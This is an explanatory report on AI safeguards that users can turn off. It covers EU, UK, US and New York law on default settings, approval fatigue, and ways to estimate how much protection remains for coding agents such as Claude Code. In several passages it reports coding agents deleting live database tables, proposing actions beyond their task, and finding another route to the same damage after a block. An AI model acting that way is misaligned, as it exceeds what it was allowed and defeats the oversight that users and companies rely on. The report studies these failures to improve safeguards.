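The ban covers more than apps built to make such images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* explains that companies also may not put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent them, and that nobody may use a system to create them. A general image generator with weak safeguards could therefore break the rules even if its maker never advertised it for undressing people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

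Enforcement may be harder than passing the law. Before the ban took effect, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled the practical arrangements, including how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide the work (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). After a new American law, activity did not fall on three forums where people made such images, according to research cited by Fontana and colleagues.

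Mantzarlis (2026), with Benjamin Shultz, reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online the day the EU ban began. Most of the biggest sites remained accessible in at least two EU countries, and outsiders could not verify what safeguards the sites used.

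## How the law treats safeguards that users can turn off

The EU's ban on nudification tools applies to the company that supplies an image generator, whatever settings its users choose. Other laws give users more control. How far a law protects people depends on both whether the company must provide a safeguard and whether the user may remove it.

People call a safeguard "voluntary" when the law doesn't require companies to provide it, or when users can turn it off. Britain's home broadband filters were voluntary in both senses, because no law required them and customers could turn them off. Speed assistance in EU cars is compulsory for manufacturers, but drivers can turn it off on every trip. Microsoft chose to add content filters to Azure, but customers need its permission to turn them off.

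### Design first, warnings last

Product-safety law has long held that a maker should first try to design a danger out of the product, then add protection against whatever remains, and rely on warnings only for the rest. A machine guard protects even a distracted operator, while a warning works only if somebody reads, remembers and follows it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sets out this order of priority in its first annex. Manufacturers must first reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. They must then protect against the risks they can't eliminate, with alarms if necessary. Finally, they must give users safety information and, where appropriate, training. The maker of a pump that feeds a drug into a vein might limit how fast the motor can run, then add an alarm for unusual doses, and then explain the remaining risks in the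 manual.

The EU AI Act has a similar list for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. *Article 9* of the Act requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they must add suitable controls where appropriate. They must also give information, and training where appropriate, to the organisations that use the system. Because the controls cover only risks that design can't eliminate, the list works much like an order of priority, although the article doesn't call it one.

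Coding agents don't normally count as high-risk, but the ranking is still useful for thinking about them. Running the agent in a sandbox with no valuable files is a design measure, a permission prompt is a protective measure, and the advice in the documentation is a warning. An off switch such as bypass mode lets the user remove the protective measure, which outside a sandbox leaves little more than the warning.

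### How much credit an optional safeguard deserves

Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use, but it doesn't ban safeguards that users can turn off. The act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

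Turning off a safeguard could count as either intended use or foreseeable misuse. If a company offers the switch for everyday work, using it is arguably part of the intended purpose. If the instructions allow it only in isolated environments, using it elsewhere is misuse, but the company can hardly call that misuse unforeseeable when its own records show that many people do it. The company has to evaluate the risk in both cases.

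Article 9 is less clear about whether a company must also do something about misuse. One paragraph calls for measures against the risks of intended use, without mentioning misuse. Another requires companies to reduce, through design, the risks they identified in the whole evaluation, which includes misuse. A company that wanted to do less could rely on the first paragraph, and a regulator could rely on the second. The regulator probably has the better argument, because the article also requires the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, and that includes the risk from use with a safeguard turned off.

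On this reading, a company should judge a safeguard by its residual effectiveness, which accounts for users who turn it off, rather than by its catch rate alone. The article also requires companies to use data collected after the product's release, so they should lower their estimate of residual effectiveness if the opt-out rate rises.

Companies must consider how much knowledge, experience and training they can expect the organisation using the system to have, and whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. A control that only trained hospital staff can loosen is therefore easier to defend than one that users of a public app can loosen.

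The act's ban on sexual deepfakes is stricter. A company whose system could foreseeably make them needs safeguards that "reliably prevent" this, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A filter that any user could turn off would hardly meet this standard, since people who wanted the images would turn it off.

### Human oversight and tired reviewers

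Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The company can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

The company must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the act. Read literally, the duty is modest, because people can know about a bias and still act on it. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment presumably knew that coding agents make mistakes, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A notice about automation bias is more likely to satisfy the wording than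 to lower that figure. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could use that word to demand evidence that reviewers catch errors.

The article doesn't mention approval fatigue, which differs slightly from automation bias. Automation bias means trusting the system too much, but a programmer with approval fatigue may thoroughly distrust an agent and still press the approve key out of habit, without looking.

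Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a high-risk system could use an automatic check like Claude Code's auto mode for most decisions. But the overseers must be "natural persons", so an AI reviewer couldn't provide all the oversight. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations can't waive this check themselves, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

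The US government's standards body, NIST, has also been collecting evidence on this problem. In January 2026, it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covered how developers measure and improve the security of agents. The *Singapore Consensus*, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), summarises several of the replies. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and Anthropic (2026) again argued against requiring approval of every action.

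All three companies sell AI agents, and agents that interrupt less are easier to sell, but the companies' description of fatigue matches the evidence from the paid testers. A company that has told a government body that people stop reading prompts would find it hard to argue later that it couldn't have foreseen that its users would do so.

In voluntary guidance for companies, Singapore's government has proposed which actions by AI agents should need approval. According to Bengio and colleagues, the guidance lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set. They also cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, which would make tired reviewers a security risk as well as a source of accidents.

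### When the EU duties apply

No company has to comply with Articles 9 and 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

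- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the delay first among the changes it advises companies to prioritise.

Before the amendments, companies had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to support that understanding but needn't guarantee any particular level, as Osborne Clarke's copy shows. This weakens the training that people might need before deciding whether to turn off a safeguard. The Commission can also limit requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 14, for some products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify them. Cars have their own safety rules, so most of the AI Act doesn't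 apply to driver assistance.

### Laws that set the default

Articles 9 and 14 leave the starting setting to the company. Some laws on children and online content deal with it directly.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how to do this recommend that, by default, minors' accounts be private and features that encourage heavy use, such as autoplay and push notifications, be turned off. Minors can loosen some settings, but platforms shouldn't encourage them to. The guidelines also recommend letting minors change a setting temporarily, such as for one session, as an alternative to changing it permanently. This would keep them from changing a setting once and forgetting about it.

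The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform has met its legal duty. They cover platforms where users share content with the public, so they may not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) lets adults turn off protections against some legal content but makes them mandatory for children. The largest social media services must offer adults controls that either reduce how much of this content they see or warn them about it. The content includes posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The service must ask each registered adult, as early as possible, whether to keep or change the default for each control. Services that allow posts encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use age checks and prevent children from seeing them.

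The adult controls came out of a dispute over free speech. An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest services state how they handled content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics said companies would remove lawful posts as a precaution, and in 2022 the government replaced the plan with optional controls. These controls let adults decide what they see, but help only those who use them.

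The act requires companies to ask adults about the default, but lets companies decide whether the controls start on or off. That decision will heavily affect how many adults use them. The starting setting greatly changed the take-up of Sky's web filter, so two services could both comply with the act and have very different shares of adults using the controls.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Such a chatbot may not talk to anyone unless the company has a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must "by default" remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually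 explicit images for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

| Rule | Starting setting | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, minors' accounts | Protective | The minor, for some settings |
| UK controls for adults | The company decides, then asks the user | The adult |
| UK rules on the most harmful content for children | On | No user |
| SB 243, suicide and self-harm procedure | On | No user |
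| SB 243, break reminders for minors | On | The law doesn't specify |

The phrase "by default" in SB 243 could mean only that the reminders must appear without anyone turning them on. It could also imply that they can be turned off, but the law doesn't specify whether the minor or a parent, if anyone, may do so. A court would probably be reluctant to let a 13-year-old turn off reminders meant for minors.

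The word "knows" may matter more, because the extra duties apply only to users the company knows are minors. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT accounts with an adult's date of birth stayed in adult mode for a week after testers said they were 13. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a court would have to decide whether telling it your age in a chat means the company knows your age. If a statement in a chat isn't enough, a company could have fewer duties because its age checks are poor.

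### When a buyer declines a safety feature

Apart from these laws, a person injured by a product can sue its maker. In most of the United States, the maker is strictly liable if the product is defective, so the injured person needn't prove carelessness. New York makes an exception for some optional safety features, which its highest court set out in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999).

In 1988, a colleague reversed a school bus into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in their employer's yard. The manufacturer, Thomas Built Buses, had offered an optional alarm that sounded whenever a bus went into reverse. The employer's president, who had worked there for more than 30 years, knew about the alarm but declined it because the yard's residential neighbours already complained about noise. He told drivers to be careful and sound the horn instead. Scarangella argued that every school bus needed the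 alarm because drivers can't see directly behind them, but she gave no specific evidence, and the court ruled for the manufacturer.

Chief Judge DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*, restated the test in 2019. A product isn't defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the feature is available.
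2. There are normal uses in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for the use they have in mind.

The exception rests on the idea that such a buyer can judge the risk better than the maker. But the buyer in *Scarangella* wasn't the person hurt. *Finding middle ground*, a legal article on how courts handle declined safety equipment, notes that it is easier to accept an argument based on the buyer's choice when the buyer is also the victim. The employer's substitute for the alarm also failed. DiFiore points out that there was no evidence that the driver sounded the horn, yet the manufacturer still benefited from the exception.

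In *Fasolas*, the Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can use the *Scarangella* exception even when the buyer rents the product to others and faces no personal danger. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days and died when a tree came through its open cab. The rental company had paid about $22,000 for the loader and hadn't bought an optional door kit costing $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million, half against the rental company and half against the manufacturer and its distributor. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor because the judge had told the jury to consider whether the loader was safe enough for the rental market. It didn't decide whether the manufacturer met the exception's three conditions.

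Judge Jenny Rivera dissented, arguing that the renter was in the best position to weigh the danger and that there was no evidence he had the information to do so. The majority replied that a rental company may know its customers well and can control who rents a machine and for what. It also has a reason to be careful, because its customers can sue it.

Lower courts have required makers to meet the first condition. In the New York Appellate Division's *Beemer v Deere Co* (2005), the maker offered evidence that the buyer was well informed, but the injured side raised enough doubt to make this a disputed question of fact. In a 2006 case, the Appellate Division let a defective design claim continue. The claim concerned a tractor that a dealer had bought without its standard rollover protection and resold to a man who later died.

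### Applying the test to software

Nobody can be sure how courts would apply this test to AI. Other states have different rules for safety equipment that buyers decline, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, does count software as a product. The analysis that follows is not settled law.

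If a professional programmer turns on bypass mode, the maker has a good argument on the first condition, because prompts were on at the start and Claude Code shows a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility. The argument is weaker if the user saved a rule for Python commands without realising that it let the agent do almost anything. As *Beemer* suggests, a maker may have to prove what the user understood, and a click is only partial evidence of that. The second condition looks easy to meet, since an agent in an isolated environment can do little damage without prompts.

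Whether the third condition is met depends on the danger. Programmers know which files and passwords are on their machines, but they often can't tell that a familiar command will delete something. If the agent damages a customer's data, the programmer's employer is in much the same position as the bus company was. Under *Scarangella*, the maker might escape liability because the employer made an informed choice, even though the customer had no part in it. The customer might then have to sue the employer.

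Turning off a safeguard that came with the product also differs from never buying an optional alarm. Makers normally have a defence when someone else's later change made a safe product dangerous. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) considered a post-hole digger whose owner had removed a plastic shield after years of use damaged it beyond repair. The machine later caught and severely injured Jessica Bowers. The New York Appellate Digest (2014) quotes the court's conclusion that the defence doesn't automatically end a case if the injured person has a plausible claim that the safety feature itself was badly designed. An earlier New York decision, *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), also limits the defence when the maker purposely designed the product to be usable without the feature. A product with a built-in off switch seems to fit that description.

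An injured person could therefore argue that constant prompts are a badly designed safeguard, because they wear out the user's attention much as the shield wore out. The evidence on approval fatigue would support this argument, but it would also make it harder to show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm, which the person must normally do. If users refuse as few dangerous commands as the paid testers did, the maker can reply that the prompt probably wouldn't have helped. The injured person would do better to compare bypass mode with an automatic check, which stopped far more of the same commands.

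The maker has a much harder case when a teenager loosens a filter. It would have to show that a 14-year-old knew the product thoroughly and could weigh a risk to their own mental health, and few courts are likely to accept that. The maker could more easily meet the second condition, because a chatbot without the filter may be safe enough for homework, but the maker must meet all three.

A parent who loosens the filter is more like the rental company in *Fasolas*. Parents know their children, but many don't understand the software, so a clear explanation when they change the setting would strengthen the maker's position. A false date of birth is a different case because the maker never offered it as an option. New York law covers unintended uses that a maker could reasonably foresee, as Rivera notes in her dissent, and teenagers have long lied about their age online.

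*Fasolas* fits app developers best. A developer who turns off a model's content filters and sells a companion app makes that choice for users who may never learn the filters existed. Under the majority's approach, the model's supplier might be able to rely on the developer's knowledge of its users, while under Rivera's, the supplier would have to take steps to inform the users themselves about the filters.

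### When a company misdescribes its safeguards

US federal law bans deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission defines as those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The agency can act even if nobody has been injured, and it needn't prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company can therefore break the law by advertising a safeguard that doesn't work as described, even if it didn't have to offer one.

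In 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney sued NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. They alleged, among other things, that the company had falsely claimed to use AI to filter out cyberbullying. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18.

An accurate claim can also mislead if it leaves out the default setting. Suppose a company advertises that its filter blocks 90% of harmful replies when switched on, but the filter is off by default and is on for only 10% of harmful replies. It then blocks only 9% of all harmful replies. Whether the advertisement is deceptive would depend on how a reasonable customer would understand it, and a note in the technical documentation might not correct a false impression.

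Parental controls raise the same issue. OpenAI's help page didn't originally mention that safety alerts take about three hours to start working. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI deceived anyone, because the FTC would also have to consider what parents had reason to expect and whether knowing about the delay would have changed what they did.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices without showing that anyone was misled. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A company could argue that a user who turned off a safeguard could have avoided the harm by leaving it on. That argument fails if an app's developer turned off the filters without telling users.

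The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company also broke a more specific rule. Instead, it obtains an order to stop the practice and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

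## Measuring how much protection remains

If a company is legally expected to account for users who turn a safeguard off, it needs to estimate residual effectiveness, which is coverage multiplied by the catch rate. Anthropic has published enough about Claude Code for a rough estimate.

### A worked estimate for Claude Code

In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, 75% of them came up where a prompt could appear. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the share stopped overall would be:

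75% × 13.6% = 10.2%

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Putting it in place of the human reviewers gives:

75% × 89% = 66.8%

Prompts would therefore stop about 10 dangerous commands in 100, and the automatic check about 67. Either published figure would be misleading on its own. An opt-out rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the protection remains, because people who keep their prompts may stop very little. The 89% figure doesn't account for sessions in which the check isn't running.

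People may use bypass mode for their longest and hardest jobs, though. Suppose that bypass sessions produce dangerous commands at twice the rate of the others. For every 75 dangerous commands in sessions with a safeguard, there are then 50 in bypass sessions instead of 25. Coverage is 75 out of 125, or 60%, and the automatic check stops about 53% of the total. In general, if *b* is the share of sessions in bypass mode and *r* is the rate of dangerous commands there relative to other sessions:

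coverage = (1 − b) ÷ (1 − b + r × b)

| Rate of dangerous commands in bypass sessions | Coverage | Stopped by people | Stopped by the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rate elsewhere | 86% | 12% | 76% |
| The same | 75% | 10% | 67% |
| Twice the rate | 60% | 8% | 53% |
| Five times the rate | 38% | 5% | 33% |

The published figures don't show which row is most accurate. The rate could be below average if most bypass sessions run in isolated environments, where even a risky command does little damage.

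The calculation also combines a 25% bypass rate among real users with catch rates from a separate study of paid testers in an artificial project. The result holds only if real users review as the testers did and real dangers resemble those in the experiment. It also assumes that nobody switched mode during a session. The 25% dates from when manual prompts were the default. If auto mode annoys people less, fewer of them will bypass it, and at a bypass rate of 10% the automatic check would stop 80% of dangers.

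Stored allow rules lower coverage further. If they let through a third of the dangerous commands in the sessions that count as protected, coverage would fall from 75% to 50%, and people would stop 7% of all dangerous commands instead of 10%. The automatic check would lose less coverage because auto mode suspends the broadest rules.

### Why the catch rate depends on the test

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code ordinary maintenance jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting services. Auto mode's check stopped 11 (46%) of the 24 actions that went beyond what the task allowed. At 75% coverage, residual effectiveness would be 34%, about half the earlier estimate. The 34% figure is uncertain, because when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, the check stopped 14 in one run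 and 8 in another.

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were plainly dangerous, whereas in these maintenance jobs a user might ask the agent to clear out old files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the check's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, so the catch rate depends partly on what users write. The agents also behaved better when the requests included the rules. Claude Code and two competing agents repeated the jobs with these clearer requests and proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A catch rate doesn't measure that improvement, because it counts only the forbidden actions that agents propose. Companies therefore need to report the amount of harm as well as the share they stopped.

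A high catch rate can also come from blocking too much. When Yang and colleagues ran the check with a stronger model, it missed only 1 of the 24 forbidden actions. But the model refused every request that reached the check's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. Users who met that many wrong blocks would have good reason to turn the check off, which would lower coverage.

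Human catch rates vary just as much. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. Using that figure instead of 13.6% would raise the first estimate from 10% to 45%.

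But these participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts described something the user hadn't asked for. Some of the unwanted actions were mild. Among the people who approved every action themselves, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. A catch rate from a task like this is therefore a poor estimate for a company that wants to know how well people stop the deletion of a database.

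### Who turns the safeguard off

Multiplying an average opt-out rate by an average catch rate assumes that the people who opt out are much like everyone else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives reasons to doubt this. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking closely, and they showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more careless approvals than the others for six of seven types of action.

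If real sessions follow this pattern, protection is weakest where mistakes do the most harm. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so a company would have to check the pattern against its own records.

One user can also account for most of the dangerous commands. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent, and only one of them runs it in bypass mode, all night on a company's servers. If that person's sessions produce 60 of the 100 dangerous commands, the opt-out rate is 0.1% but coverage is 40%. Coverage would rise to 100% if that person left. Companies should calculate coverage with and without their heaviest users. They should also treat each user, not each command, as one observation when they calculate the margin of error.

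### What the agent can reach

Even a complete count of who turned off approval prompts would not show how much damage each agent could do. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe three developers on one team who had disabled approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held login details for the company's live databases. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Both were temporary tables the developers had made themselves, so no data was lost.

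Usage records would list these developers as having "approvals disabled", just like someone who runs an agent in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, and a count of accidents would class them as safe. Neither measure would reveal that the set-up had no way to distinguish a temporary table from a customer database before the agent deleted it. Salomon and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the combination of settings, login details and task, and that a security team should record how long the combination lasted as well as what the agent did. They work for a company that sells security for coding agents, and the underlying records are confidential, so the case can't show how common such set-ups are. But it does show why the 25% would be more useful if Anthropic divided it into sessions in isolated environments, sessions on personal computers and sessions with access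 to live systems.

It is also better to report each level of severity separately, with the number of cases, than to combine them in a weighted average. On the scale Anthropic used to grade harm, 0 is a reversible mistake such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 is something like leaking a company's entire source code. Suppose 99 dangerous commands would each set work back by an hour and one would set it back by 500 hours. A safeguard that stops 89 of the smaller ones but misses the largest stops 89% of the commands but prevents only 15% of the damage. If it stops the largest and 88 others, it still stops 89% of the commands but prevents 98% of the damage. When a single event can change the result that much, a weighted average is too unstable to be much use.

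### What happens after a block

Blocking a command does not always prevent harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that when a user or a check refuses permission, agents look for another route, which may do the same damage. Checks can also block the wrong commands. When Wu and colleagues, who developed Caper, tested approval systems, a checker called TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87% of the tasks in the hidden-harm set, but it blocked the command that did the damage in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. Researchers therefore need to check the final state of the files, as Wu and colleagues did, as well as count the blocks.

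Users can also get around a block by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. If they did this after one in ten correct blocks, the 67% in the worked example would fall to 60%.

Other users may move to a less safe tool, and the company's own figures would then improve more than safety does. Take the case in which 40 of every 100 dangerous commands come from bypass sessions. If the company removes bypass mode and half of those 40 commands move to a competing tool with no checks, the company will see 80 dangerous commands, all with the check on, and correctly report stopping 89% of them. Across both tools, 71% of dangerous commands would be stopped. That is still well above the original 53%, and the gain would disappear only if all 40 commands moved. To find out how many moved, the company would have to ask the users who left, or their employers, who can often see which tools their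 staff use.

Strict rules don't always drive people away. In 2013, Microsoft began requiring all consumer account holders to add a second way of proving their identity. Microsoft (2023) reports that customer retention rose by more than 5%, although many teams inside the company had feared that users would hate the requirement.

### Study designs

The estimate for Claude Code rests on usage records and one experiment. Other kinds of study could replace its weakest assumptions.

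| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How often a safeguard is on, and for whom | They don't show what a safeguard would have stopped while it was off |
| Planted test events | The catch rate during ordinary work | They cover only dangers that the testers thought of |
| Random assignment of the default | How much the default changes total harm | Serious harm is rare, so the groups must be very large |
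| Staggered rollout | The same, if the groups would otherwise have changed alike | The groups that go first usually differ from the rest |
| Before-and-after audit | Whether harm fell | It can't separate the new default from other changes |

A company can learn more from its usage records by running the automatic check silently on a random sample of sessions in every mode. The check would log what it would have blocked, and people would examine some of the actions it flagged and some it didn't. If they found 20 dangerous commands per 10,000 bypass sessions and 10 per 10,000 other sessions, *r* in the formula above would be 2. The check would miss some dangers, but the ratio would still be right if it missed the same share in every mode. Microsoft planned something similar for new sign-in policies in 2023, logging their results for 90 days before enforcing them.

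Planting test events among real ones can show whether users read the prompts they leave on. The best demonstration of this method comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The setting changed as well as the frequency of cancer, but the result is a reason not to trust a catch rate from any test in which danger is common. Dangerous commands are presumably rare in ordinary programming too.

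A company could plant harmless test prompts among real ones, with users' consent, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. With 200 planted prompts and a catch rate near 14%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Planting too many would distort the result. In laboratory experiments on a similar screening method, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found evidence that test cases made people more willing to report a tumour, but no convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

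The most direct way to measure the remaining protection is to assign default settings at random. A company would start half of its new users with one default and half with another, then compare the harm in the two groups, counting everyone in their original group even if they later changed the setting. The difference would include the effects of opting out, stored rules and unread prompts, so the company wouldn't have to estimate each one. But the trial would have to be large if serious harm were rare. If it occurred in one session in 10,000, the trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half, and more if a few users accounted for many of the sessions. A popular coding agent could probably reach that number, but a small app couldn't.

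Yan's experiment assigned people to different permission designs. People who set their own rules in advance saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve each action, but they blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The comparison was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set its own rules.

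A trial can also reveal problems that a catch rate doesn't measure. In an American hospital trial, some prescribers who ordered a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that can interact with it got an alert that was very hard to override. Penn Medicine reports that they gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

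Companies more often change a default in stages. In March 2023, GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at sign-in, for one group of users at a time. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) describes a plan to check for lockouts, account recoveries and support requests after each group. Its *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. But GitHub chose the groups by their importance to other people's software, and the published results cover take-up and support requests, not stolen accounts.

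Claude Code's switch to auto mode as the default offers a similar opportunity, because it reached the individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026 and the remaining plans later. Suppose serious harm fell from 10 to 6 cases per 100,000 sessions on the early plans, and from 8 to 7 on the plans that had not yet switched. The second group suggests that the rate would have fallen by one case anyway, so the new default would account for the other three. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That may not hold, because the later group included Enterprise customers, who have administrators and company rules that individual users lack.

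Comparing the early plans only with their own past would give much weaker evidence. The software had more than sixty releases in the eleven weeks after 26 August, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Any of them could have changed how often the agent does harm. Hospital researchers often neglect a simpler problem of this kind, seasonal change. Only 21.4% of the before-and-after studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* allowed for it.

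### Google's two-step verification rollout

In 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity, for people who hadn't set it up themselves. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and required another 2 million YouTube creators to use it. Kim wrote that this cut the number of compromised accounts among those users by 50%.

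AI companies should be able to give this kind of figure, because it describes real attacks on people who received a new default. But Kim did not give the method, the number of compromised accounts or the period, and it is unclear which groups Google compared. Kim's wording suggests that Google compared the same users before and after the change, while 9to5Google (2022) quotes the company as comparing them with "those not enrolled".

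If the 50% fall is a before-and-after figure, and account theft had fallen by 30% everywhere for other reasons, two-step verification would have reduced theft by only about 29%. If Google instead compared two groups, they may have differed from the start, because it enrolled only accounts that were already suitably set up, according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022). Google also didn't say how many people turned the protection off again. Since it enrolled people over many months, it could have compared those it had enrolled with similar users it hadn't yet enrolled.

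Microsoft has published more about a similar change for organisations. When stronger sign-in was free but opt-in, 1.8% of active users had it. In 2019, Microsoft turned it on by default for new customer organisations, and more than 80% of them left it on. From 2022 it did the same for existing customers, and more than 94% kept it. The organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromises than those without. The comparison has the same weaknesses as Google's. Microsoft aimed the rollout to existing customers at organisations that had never changed their security settings, and elsewhere it compares the protected organisations with all its customers, not just the unprotected ones.

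Both results are well below the 99.2% reduction reported in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), which compared commercial accounts that used a second proof of identity with accounts that didn't. That figure is closer to a catch rate because it describes accounts with the protection on, and it may also reflect the careful habits of people who chose to use it. The companies, accounts and methods differ too much for the gap to show how much protection people lost by opting out. But a company that quoted 99% as the expected benefit of a new default would probably be overstating it.

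### Figures a company should publish

For each safeguard that users can switch off, a company should publish:

- The share of users and sessions with the safeguard off, with a definition of an active user and a breakdown by what the product could reach at the time.
- The share of dangerous actions that occurred with the safeguard on, calculated with and without the heaviest users.
- The share of actions that skipped review because of stored rules or built-in exceptions.
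- The catch rate during ordinary work for each main kind of danger, together with the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked.
- What followed a block, including how often the user switched modes, ran the action personally or stopped using the product.
- The number of confirmed harms per million sessions at each level of severity, with harm to third parties counted separately.
- The change in these figures after a new default, alongside a group that hadn't yet received it.

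## Which protections should not be optional

Figures like these can show how much protection is lost when people turn a safeguard off. Whether they should be able to turn it off is partly a question of values, so people who accept the same figures can still disagree.

### Who should decide

On one view, adults should control their own tools. They know things the maker can't, such as whether a coding agent is running in an isolated environment or whether a snowplough is covering a truck's sensors. Unnecessary blocks also get in their way, and the maker rarely hears about it. Off switches provide useful evidence too. Honda's customers often turned off lane warnings but almost never collision warnings, so the company could tell which needed work. Without the switches, annoyed drivers might have ignored the warnings, and an inspector would have found every warning on and no sign of a problem.

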